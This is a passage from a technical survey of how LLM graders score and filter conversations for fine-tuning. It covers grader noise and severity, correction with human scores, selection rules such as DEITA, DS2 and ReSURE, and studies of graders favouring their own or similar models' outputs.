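The noise had a standard deviation of about 6% of the scale in Yagubyan's study and 4% in Sunkavalli's. The spread in quality was about 7% of the scale for Yagubyan's responses and 12% for Sunkavalli's essays. Most of the difference in reliability therefore comes from the wider range of essay quality. The lower temperature probably also helped, as did adding up five sub-scores for each essay, since some of their noise would cancel out.

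The same grader can thus look reliable or unreliable depending on the sample. With the noise that Yagubyan measured, a pool whose quality varied with a standard deviation of 2 points would give a single-run reliability of about 0.92. A mixed pool of raw conversations may well vary that much. After a first filter removes the worst conversations, the rest are closer in quality, so the grader's reliability on them is lower. A developer should measure reliability on the conversations that the grader has to tell apart.

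### Consistent graders that disagree with people

Severity was the larger problem for the essay graders. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays an average of 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The human scores came from practice websites that do not document their raters, so the human baseline is uncertain, but this does not affect the 219-point gap between the two models. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33%.

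A developer who chose a grader by its correlation with human scores would not see these differences in severity, because correlation ignores a constant difference between scores. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 on the Portuguese essays. Lowering the temperature to zero changed the average severity of each of the 11 models tested by only 9 points out of 1,000 at most.

The essay graders were consistent, but each erred in its own direction, and averaging did not make up for these errors. Sunkavalli compared the graders' three-run averages with trained human raters' scores on four sets of English essays. On three of the sets, even the best model was further from the human scores than a second trained rater was.

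Tiwari found an even wider gap between consistency and accuracy. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small models that run on local hardware, scored 300 short responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same responses.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Signed bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |
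| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

The more consistent grader was less accurate. Llama's three runs were nearly always identical, so averaging them could hardly change anything, and the average was still 23 points too high. The study is narrow because GPT-2, a very small and old model, wrote all the responses, and the human raters agreed unusually closely. But it clearly shows that a grader can have almost no noise and a large bias.

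A grader can be both consistent and accurate when the task is easy to check. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests models on factual questions that call for lists, and uses gpt-oss-120b to check each item against a reference answer. The paper repeated the grading of three models' answers five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86.3% and 89.9% of the 9,045 answers got the same score every time, and no model's average moved by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate check of 3,313 list items, the grader agreed with people on 92.8%.

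This model graded the LLM-jp-4 data, but the result is weak evidence about its scores there, because deciding whether a name matches a reference is much easier than rating the overall quality of a chat response. The steady averages also hide changes in the individual scores, which selection depends on. More than 10% of the answers got a different score in at least one run.

### Correcting severity with human scores

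If the grader's severity were the same for every conversation, it would be easy to correct. A developer whose grader is 1 point too lenient could subtract 1 from every score or raise the cutoff by 1. A rule that keeps the top 10% of the pool would need no correction, because a constant shift doesn't change the ranking.

Sunkavalli tested this kind of correction on held-out Portuguese essays. Before correction, the graders' typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 191 points. Subtracting each grader's average error on ten human-scored essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. A linear correction, which also stretches or shrinks the scale, reached 154. A more flexible method, which matched the distribution of the grader's scores to the human distribution, did worse at 178 because it overfitted the small sample.

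*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also favours a simple linear correction when there are about 100 human-scored examples, but found that a flexible method worked better with 1,500. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) proposes a new version of distribution matching that starts from a small human-scored set. For most developers, a linear correction seems the sensible starting point.

The correction applies only to the model version and prompt that produced the scores. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched versions halfway through a pool would be applying two different cutoffs without knowing it. In the same study, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, so a developer can check for a change by scoring a small fixed set of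 conversations with both versions.

Even a corrected grader can make many wrong decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest graders, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Its total error rate fell from 57% to 26%, and most of the remaining mistakes came from disagreement with people about particular essays. Repeat runs and a better estimate of average severity can't correct those mistakes.

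## Turning scores into a training set

To turn scores into training data for the student, the developer has to decide where to set the cutoff, whether to rank all topics together, and whether to remove low-scoring conversations or give them less weight. In some experiments, these decisions mattered more than the choice of grader.

### A fixed cutoff or a fixed budget

Conversations can be selected with a cutoff, which keeps every conversation at or above a minimum score, or with a budget, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, such as the best 10,000. If the grader scores every conversation too harshly or too leniently by the same amount, a budget still selects the same conversations. However, it selects the full number even when most of the pool is bad, so it can let bad conversations into the training set.

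Many pipelines discard examples that score below a cutoff. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns pre-training documents into question-and-answer pairs, uses a small grader called Flow Judge to score each pair from 1 to 5, and keeps only pairs that score at least 4. The scale runs from off-topic answers at 1 to answers without vague or repetitive content at 5, so a wrong answer that is concise and on topic might pass. *LegalOne* requires at least 7 out of 10 both overall and on every criterion.

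When scores bunch together, a small change in the cutoff greatly changes how much of the pool is kept. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the grader in *Bagpiper*, the lowest quarter of the pool ended at 3.00 and the highest quarter began at 3.38, so raising the cutoff from 3 to 3.38 would have cut the share kept from 75% to about 25%.

AlpaGasus, a 2023 project, popularised filtering training data by a model's scores. Chen and colleagues started with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 single-turn examples whose responses came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They gave ChatGPT each instruction, any accompanying input and the response, and asked it for a score from 0 to 5 on a single quality, which was accuracy in the main experiment. After looking at a histogram of the scores, they set the cutoff at 4.5, which left 9,229 examples, or 18% of the pool.

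A cutoff of 4.0 would have left about 39,000 examples, so roughly 30,000, more than half the pool, scored at least 4 but less than 4.5. A developer limited to 20,000 examples would have had to choose among these with little or no basis in the scores.

Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 selected examples. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, shown in both orders, and rated these models higher than models trained on all 52,002 examples or on a random selection of 9,229. The looser cutoff of 4.0 helped less. Models trained on the data it selected did better than those trained on the full data on two of the four test sets, and no differently on the other two.

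Three people also compared the 13B model trained on the selected data with its full-data counterpart on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the selected-data model won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64. This is good evidence that the smaller set was better than the full one, but the three people did not judge a model trained on the random selection.

The benchmark results were weaker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, both students scored higher when trained on the full data than on the selected data (40.9% against 38.8% for the 7B model). The selected data beat the random selection on all four benchmarks, though sometimes barely. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, it led by one problem for each student.

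### Training a cheaper scorer

ChatGPT was too expensive to grade very large pools. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, used it to grade a small sample and trained two cheaper models to imitate the grades. Their method, DEITA, builds the scorers as follows:

1. Take 2,000 random examples from Alpaca.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it harder each time, for instance by adding constraints or reasoning steps. This gives six versions.
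3. Show ChatGPT all six versions in one prompt and have it rank and score them for complexity.
4. Train LLaMA 7B to predict the complexity score from the instruction.
5. Do the same for quality. ChatGPT improves each response five times and scores the six versions, and another LLaMA 7B learns to predict the quality score from the instruction and response.

ChatGPT tended to give most examples similar scores when it saw them separately. Showing it the versions together forces it to compare them and spread out the scores.

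The two small models then score every turn in the pool. If turn t has quality q_t and complexity c_t, a conversation with T turns gets:

score = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q_Tc_T

Because the two scores are multiplied, a turn needs both high quality and high complexity to rank high. A quality of 5 and a complexity of 1 give 5, while 3 and 3 give 9, so an excellent answer to an easy question ranks below a middling answer to a harder one. Summing the products across turns favours long conversations. Four turns with 3 and 3 total 36, more than the 25 for a single turn with 5 and 5. A bad turn can only add to the total, so the sum penalises bad turns even less than the mean does.

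The selection itself is a single pass through the ranking:

1. Sort the pool by score, highest first, and start with an empty training set.
2. Take the next conversation and find its nearest neighbour among those already selected, using vectors from LLaMA 13B.
3. Skip the conversation if the two are too similar. Otherwise add it.
4. Stop when the training set reaches the budget.

The paper's similarity threshold is 0.9, but its text and printed algorithm contradict each other on how to apply it. According to the text, a conversation is added if its cosine distance from its nearest neighbour is above 0.9, but the algorithm adds it if the distance is below 0.9. Texts at a distance of 0.9 would be almost unrelated, so 0.9 is probably the maximum similarity allowed before a conversation counts as a near-duplicate.

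To test each part separately, Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected 6,000 examples from a stronger pool of 300,000 and a weaker one of 100,000, and trained LLaMA 13B on them. The table shows the resulting MT-Bench scores.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's quality scores, 50,000 candidates | 5.61 | 4.44 |
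| DEITA quality scores, 50,000 candidates | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA quality scores, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| DEITA complexity scores, whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |

When choosing from 50,000 candidates in the stronger pool, DEITA's quality scores did no better than random selection. They did better only when choosing from all 300,000, so much of the benefit of a cheap scorer may come from being able to grade more candidates. In the weaker pool, taking the longest responses worked about as well as using the quality scorer. ChatGPT's rewriting added depth and detail to the responses, so the scorer may partly have learned to measure length.

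The full method, with both scores and the similarity check, reached 6.46 on the stronger pool. The advantage was larger with Mistral 7B as the student, which scored 7.22 when trained on 6,000 selected examples and 5.89 when trained on 10,000 random ones. Results on tests with fixed answers were less clear. With Llama 2 13B, the selected data led by 1.4 points on an average of four tests, but the entire lead came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Random data did better on two of the other three tests and about equally well on the third.

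DEITA also found that a model trained on about 3,000 selected examples matched the MT-Bench score of one trained on all 300,000, and that scores rose and then fell as the selection grew. A developer can find the best size by trying a few, which takes little compute when the sets are this small.

Later work has further reduced the compute needed for scoring. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, a small classifier computes the score from a small language model's internal activations, so the model doesn't have to write out a grade. Training on data filtered this way gave about the same results as training on data filtered by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and both generally beat training on randomly chosen data.

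### Correcting scores with a transition matrix

A scorer trained on grades copies their errors. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents DS2, a method that tries to find and correct such errors without human scores. DS2 starts from a score transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that a conversation with a given true score receives each possible grade.

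Here is a small invented example, with 10,000 conversations and only three scores.

| True score | Graded 3 | Graded 4 | Graded 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,500 (70%) | 1,250 (25%) | 250 (5%) | 5,000 |
| 4 | 450 (15%) | 2,100 (70%) | 450 (15%) | 3,000 |
| 5 | 100 (5%) | 500 (25%) | 1,400 (70%) | 2,000 |
| All | 4,050 | 3,850 | 2,100 | 10,000 |

The percentages form the matrix. A true 3 has a 25% chance of getting a 4. Among the conversations graded 4, however, 1,250 of 3,850 (32%) are true 3s, because true 3s are so common in this pool. Only 2,100, or 55%, deserve their 4. This is Bayes' rule:

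P(true 4 | graded 4) = P(graded 4 | true 4) × P(true 4) / P(graded 4) = 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.385 = 0.55

In practice the true scores are unknown, so Pang and colleagues estimate the matrix by comparing the grades of similar examples. They convert each example into a vector and assume that examples with very similar vectors, called neighbours, have the same true score. If so, the grades of two neighbours work like two separate gradings of the same example, and any disagreement between them reveals a grading error.

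In the invented pool, the chance that the first of two neighbours gets a 3 and the other gets a 4 is:

0.5 × 0.70 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.12

Each term multiplies one true score's share of the pool by the chance of a 3 and the chance of a 4 for that score. To work backwards from such frequencies, the method counts how often each combination of grades occurs among an example and its two nearest neighbours, then looks for the matrix and the shares of true scores that would produce those counts.

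The assumption about neighbours is a serious weakness. Two answers to the same question can have nearly identical vectors even if one contains a false step, which is the kind of difference a grader needs to catch. Comparing neighbours also can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes on all of them. If it gave every true 3 a 4, the neighbours' scores would match and the method would find nothing to correct.

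The matrix shows how many grades to correct, but not which ones. In the example, 1,750 of the 4s are wrong. DS2 would find the 4s that differ most from their neighbours' grades and replace each with the grade that best fits its neighbours. This could pull too many examples towards the most common grade, so Pang and colleagues add a confidence measure that limits the changes. They then rank the pool by corrected score and break ties in favour of examples that lie far from their neighbours.

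In the test, three models graded a pool of 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. The graders disagreed widely. Only 229 examples got a 5 from both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, about 5.5% of Llama's 5s. According to the estimated matrix, Mistral 7B had a 48% chance of giving a 1 to an example whose true score was 3.

Llama 3.1 8B then trained on 10,000 selected examples, or 3.3% of the pool. The table gives its average score on five tests with fixed answers. It averaged 57.7 after training on the full pool and 57.4 after training on 10,000 random examples.

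| Selection rule | GPT-4o-mini as grader | Llama 3.1 8B as grader | Mistral 7B as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, as in AlpaGasus | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| DS2 without corrected scores | 60.2 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Full DS2 | 61.4 | 60.2 | 61.1 |

Correcting the scores added between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Selecting examples with uncorrected DS2 instead of by highest score alone added between 1.1 and 2.1 points, and with every grader, that was more than the correction added. Those two selection rules differ mainly in how they treat ties, so choosing varied examples among those with equal scores seems to have helped more than correcting the scores.

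The results behind these averages also vary widely between tests. With GPT-4o-mini grading the training data, full DS2 scored 11 points higher than random selection on TruthfulQA but 2 points lower on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Still, no model grades the test answers, so the gains can't come from a grader's preference for certain answers.

### When most scores are at the top

When nearly every conversation gets full marks, the main problem is breaking ties. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to grade two large open training sets, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. In both sets, nearly 90% of the multi-turn conversations scored 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, about 8% scored 4, and only 2% scored lower. SmolTalk has 718,164 multi-turn conversations, so well over 600,000 of them have the top score, and no cutoff on this score could pick out the best half.

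Single-turn examples were easier to separate. Djuhera and colleagues scored each response with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences, and subtracted the score of another model's answer to the same prompt. The differences formed a rough bell curve. The team did not use this method for whole conversations because generating comparable ones would have taken too much computing.

Conversations often scored 5 even when the grader rated the opening request as poor. In one example, the user began with a vague request and clarified it later, and the assistant eventually gave a good answer. Such recoveries may explain why a poor opening doesn't lower the score much, but confirming that 90% of the conversations deserve full marks would require human scores for a sample.

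A developer can detect this problem by plotting a few thousand scores before grading the whole pool. Djuhera and colleagues compared two graders on 30,000 examples from each set and rejected Qwen2 72B because it rated too many opening requests "excellent". If every available grader gives mostly scores near the top, narrower questions about each turn, like those in MDS, may separate the conversations better than another overall score.

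### One ranking or a quota per topic

A single ranking also favours whatever topics the grader scores highly. Among the single-turn examples in Tulu 3, mathematics and coding rarely scored below zero, while advice, brainstorming and creative writing scored as low as −12. A cutoff at zero would leave mostly mathematics and code.

The alternative is to use a quota, ranking each topic separately and taking a fixed share from each. Suppose a pool has 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 about personal advice, and the developer wants 2,000. If coding scores are much higher, a single ranking of the whole pool could take all 2,000 from coding, while an equal quota takes the best 1,000 of each. The quota is clearly better if the grader is just harsher on advice. If the advice really is worse, the quota lets in weaker conversations, though the student may still need examples of advice. Human scores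 for a small sample from each topic can show which is the case.

Djuhera and colleagues tested a compromise. They first sampled about 100,000 examples from each dataset and filtered them strictly. They kept multi-turn conversations only if they had an excellent opening request and a score of 5, and single-turn examples only if they had an excellent request and a reward above the median. This left about 80,000 examples, only 12% of which were requests for information, compared with 25% in Tulu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk.

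The team then looked for topics whose share had fallen too far and readmitted examples from them under slightly looser rules, such as accepting a good opening request instead of requiring an excellent one. This added only 3,000 examples. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 66.6% to 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and solved four more of the 164 HumanEval problems. Its average over 14 tests rose from 48.33 to 48.55, still below the 48.88 it reached with the unfiltered SmolTalk sample.

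On the full datasets, the same recipe produced TuluTalk, a set of 808,000 examples. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.62 after training on TuluTalk, 51.38 on SmolTalk, 50.32 on Tulu 3 and 50.74 on the two sets combined. TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk is only 0.24 points, but TuluTalk is 27% smaller than SmolTalk. The reported comparisons do not include a random selection of the same size, so it is hard to say how much the grading contributed.

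### Lowering the weight instead of removing

A developer who doesn't trust a cutoff can instead use ReSURE, the loss-weighting method from Du and colleagues. During training, it tracks the mean and standard deviation of the loss separately for conversations of each length. A conversation gets full weight unless its loss exceeds this threshold:

threshold = mean loss + one standard deviation

Above the threshold, the weight falls smoothly:

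weight = exp(−(loss − threshold) / threshold)

With a threshold of 2, a loss of 3 gives a weight of 0.61 and a loss of 4 gives 0.37. A minimum weight, which depends on the other examples in the batch, keeps any conversation from dropping out completely. The method excludes high-loss conversations when it updates the mean and standard deviation, so a run of bad data does not raise the threshold.

Du and colleagues compared this with filtering, in which a reward model selected the top 75% of the data. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and the matching baseline scores suggest the training data was ChatAlpaca, one of their higher-rated datasets. MT-Bench-Ext is a separate test of longer conversations.

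| Training | MT-Bench | MT-Bench-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.13 | 6.64 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered data | 7.15 | 6.68 |
| ReSURE without the loss-based weights | 7.19 | 6.70 |
| ReSURE | 7.29 | 6.76 |
| ReSURE on filtered data | 7.58 | 7.35 |

In the fourth row, the method without the weights still scored 0.22 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on MT-Bench, and the weights added only 0.10. On MT-Bench-Ext, the weights added 0.06 out of a total gain of 0.77. Most of the improvement on this dataset must therefore come from some other difference in the training setup. Filtering, by contrast, helped with both kinds of training.

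Loss is also an imperfect sign of quality. A correct answer to an unfamiliar question can have a high loss, and ReSURE would then reduce its weight. It would not reduce the weight of a mistake that has a low loss because the student already tends to make it. ReSURE also applies one weight to the whole conversation, including the good turns.

If the grader scores each turn, a developer could exclude individual replies from training. In the earlier example of a conversation with scores of 9, 9, 8, 3 and 9, the developer could keep the fourth reply in the text as context but leave it out of the loss, so the student would not be trained to produce it. The fifth reply would still need a separate check.

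### What developers disclose

Published accounts of these decisions vary widely in detail. Djuhera and colleagues complain that even the documentation of open datasets often describes the curation steps briefly and the choice of mixture vaguely. *LegalOne* gives the scale, the cutoff and the size of the final set (500,000 examples, including open data), but describes its grader only as a general language model, so an outsider can't tell how strict a 7 was. The LLM-jp-4 team names its grader and reports how many prompts survived from each source, so readers can see how the mix of topics changed. *Bagpiper* includes the quartiles of the scores from two graders, which show whether the cutoff separated any examples from the rest.

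Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a different use of a grader in enough detail to reproduce most of it. To keep test questions out of the training data, Nvidia first searched both for shared word sequences and similar meanings. It sent only pairs above a set level of overlap to Claude Opus 4.6, which ran at temperature zero and saw at most 8,000 characters of each text. Nvidia removed a training example if Claude labelled it as contaminating with a severity of at least 3, a score that measures leaked test questions rather than the quality of replies.

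## Testing whether the grader shares the generator's faults

A grader sometimes passes a bad conversation because the grader resembles the model that wrote it. The two models may have a similar style, so the grader scores familiar wording and layout too highly. They may also make the same mistakes. If both learned a false claim in training, a reply that repeats it will look correct to the grader. Both problems can arise when the same model writes and grades the answers, as in LLM-jp-4, and also when the two models are different.

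Mistakes that the grader shares with the generator are harder to correct for than a shared style. When a single generator wrote the whole pool, the grader's preference for its style should raise most scores by a similar amount, and a higher cutoff can offset that. In a pool from several generators, the preference also gives one of them an unfair advantage. A shared mistake raises the scores of particular bad conversations, which can then score as high as good ones.

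### A shared fault in the worked example

In the earlier example, the grader passed 30% of the 4,000 bad conversations. Suppose that 1,000 of them contain a fault the grader shares, such as a common misconception about a medicine, and that the grader passes 90% of these and 10% of the other 3,000.

| | Pool | Kept | Share of pool | Share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conversations | 6,000 | 5,400 | 60% | 81.8% |
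| Bad, shared fault | 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 13.6% |
| Bad, other faults | 3,000 | 300 | 30% | 4.5% |

Precision is still 82% and recall 90%, so the filter looks the same as before by those measures. But conversations with the shared fault make up 13.6% of the kept set, compared with 10% of the pool. A student trained on the filtered data would therefore get more examples of the misconception than one trained on a random selection of the same size.

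A stricter cutoff may not help with the shared fault. Suppose it passes 80% of the good conversations, 80% of those with the shared fault and 2% of the other bad ones. The kept set has 4,800 good conversations, 800 with the shared fault and 60 with other faults. Precision rises to 85%, but the proportion of kept conversations with the shared fault also rises, to 14.1%.

### Early evidence of self-preference

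Researchers first studied the problem as self-preference, a grader's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by another model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then had them compare the summaries in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. All three models favoured their own summaries over those by people and by the other models.

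According to the paper, models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and self-preference grew in line with recognition. The evidence was weaker for pointwise grading, where the models scored summaries one at a time. Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries from every source, though the two GPT models still showed signs of self-preference.

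Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality, so a model might have preferred its own summaries because they were better. They offered an indirect argument against this explanation. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about which summaries were better, or if both chose at random, their average preferences for their own summaries would add up to 1. The actual sums were higher, so on some pairs each model must have preferred its own summary, which shows that the models disagreed but not which one was wrong.

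### Swapping in another model's bad answer

Later studies used questions with known answers and counted how often a grader chose its own wrong answer over a right one. A grader could do this without favouring its own answers, because a model that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer. It will then sometimes choose the wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and found other models whose answers were also worse than that reference. The grader then compared each bad answer with the reference, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is the average difference over these questions:

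excess = P(grader picks its own bad answer) − P(grader picks another model's bad answer)

For example, on a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own worse answer with an average probability of 54%, compared with 34% for other models' worse answers. The difference is 20 points, so most of the 54% did not depend on who wrote the answer.

The team applied the control to the experiments of four earlier papers, including the one on news summaries, using 16 models and nine datasets. It concluded that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. In the results, about 10% remained after the control, although the abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% did.

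That average covers the 50 combinations of grader and dataset outside the news summaries. In these, graders picked their own worse answer 39% of the time, and the average excess was only 5 points. The 89.6% includes reductions of more than 100%, where graders favoured other models' bad answers over their own, so it is not strictly a share. The excess was still statistically significant in 28 of all 54 combinations, so the control reduces self-preference but does not remove it.

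| Grader | Test | Picked its own worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MMLU | 67.6% | +17.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
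| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The larger Qwen2.5 models had the most persistent bias. The 72B model also showed an excess of 10.3 points on coding problems. The bias of other graders varied by task. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest excess on MMLU and none on mathematics. Some of these samples are very small because strong models get few questions wrong. For example, the mathematics result for Qwen2.5 72B is based on 20 questions.

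On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both favoured other models' worse summaries over their own, by 18 to 23 points. This only partly undercuts the 2024 finding, because the comparison models for GPT-4 included newer ones such as DeepSeek-V3, whose summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both were worse than the reference.

Having the grader reason before giving its verdict did not reliably reduce the excess. Reasoning cut it by more than half for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, to 9.7 points, but about doubled it for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, to 18.9 points.

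The result is only partly reassuring for someone choosing training data. A grader that is equally easy to fool with any model's bad answers has no self-preference by this measure, but it still passes those answers. The control also subtracts any mistake that the grader and the comparison models share.

Roytburg and colleagues ran a second version that helps separate style from shared mistakes, because it used only comparison answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the grader's own. Averaged over the mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B still favoured their own answers by 8 to 13 points, while the other eight models did not. Since the conclusions were the same, those three models must have been responding to their own reasoning or wording.

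### Keeping the text fixed and changing the grader

Another way to measure self-preference is to give the same text to several graders. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is better than looking at one grader's scores. In the study, four families of open models compared responses written by models from the same four families. The Qwen grader favored Qwen responses 16 points more than it favored the others. Part of this gap arose because Qwen had written the best responses, which the other graders also favored. The Qwen grader's support for Qwen responses was only 7.6 points higher than the other graders' support for them.

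The grader from the weakest family, Yi, instead looked less biased than it was. It rated Yi responses about the same as other responses, but supported them 7.6 points more than the other graders did. After the correction, the graders from all four families favoured their own family's responses, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Familiarity seems to explain much of this. On average, the graders assigned about twice the probability to each token of a response from their own family. Adding token probability to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This result is correlational, but it is consistent with graders scoring predictable text higher.

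Current models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question with the names hidden. On average, a grader placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other graders did. The gap was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Removing the rubric made little difference. In simulated consultations of two to eight messages, the average gap fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

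This doesn't contradict the earlier control, because the two tests measure different things. A model that values completeness will tend to write complete answers and rank them highly, which shows up as self-preference in the comparison between graders. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the study can't show whether a grader or its peers ranked them better.

Ranks and scores also gave different results. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, presumably because it scored strictly in general. A developer who uses pointwise scores therefore needs to check how the grader scores other models' text, to separate strictness from self-preference.

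Some graders are harder on their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside models had scored almost equally. They counted how often a grader chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrary answer from another model. The result ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured themselves and nine favoured others. Subtracting this baseline doesn't remove every difference in style, so a grader that both likes and writes long answers still counts as favouring itself. This hardly matters for choosing training data, since the effect on selection is the same.

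In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference without differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's choices from 1 to 7. The models had recognisably different tastes, but self-preference was 0.003 points after the team adjusted for how severely each model graded and the quality of the choices, and dropped two graders that gave nearly everything the same score. This is a single creative task, but it suggests that self-preference depends more on wording than on a taste for the same content.

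Labels had a clearer effect. Telling a grader that a selection was its own, instead of another model's, raised the score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. But in the medical study, showing the models' real names slightly weakened self-preference. Either way, the grading prompt should leave out who wrote the conversation, since grading doesn't require that information.

If the same grader later evaluates the student, the student may benefit from the same preferences, a problem known as preference leakage.

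### Mistakes that both models make

Shared mistakes are common even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

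More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. After accounting for accuracy, having the same developer added only 2 to 7 percentage points to this agreement. Using a grader from another company is therefore sensible, but most of the overlap in mistakes remains.

To see how this affects grading, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked down right answers to questions that it had got wrong. The error in the generator's measured accuracy is:

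inflation = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(generator right, grader wrong)

Suppose the generator answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the grader answers 900 correctly. Both are wrong on 80 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 48 of those. The generator is right on 20 questions that the grader gets wrong. If the grader accepts only answers that match its own, it keeps 680 right answers and 48 wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 72.8% instead of 70%. The measurement is off by only 2.8 points, but every wrong answer in the kept set is a mistake that both models make, and the set is missing the 20 right answers that could have corrected the grader's mistakes.

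Most graders read the response instead of comparing it with an answer of their own, which gives them a chance to notice a false step. Similarity between the grader and the generator still seems to matter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used vectors to compare models' solutions to the same problems and found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong solutions. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker in another family. Comparing vectors requires no human labels, so a developer could use it to rule out the graders most similar to the generator before a proper test.

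*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more directly. Six small models that can read images answered medical questions about scans and other pictures. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis accounted for some graders being more lenient and some models' mistakes being easier to miss.

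All six models were more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A grader that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% of its own at the low end and 90% at the high end. These are small models tested on a hard visual task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text conversations with stronger graders.

Having the grader solve the problem before it sees the answer often failed as a remedy in the same study. When the models tried again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they produced the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. A narrower check worked somewhat better. The first step was to name a visible detail that would separate the answer from an alternative, and the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers, but also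 overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones.

### Testing one grader on one generator

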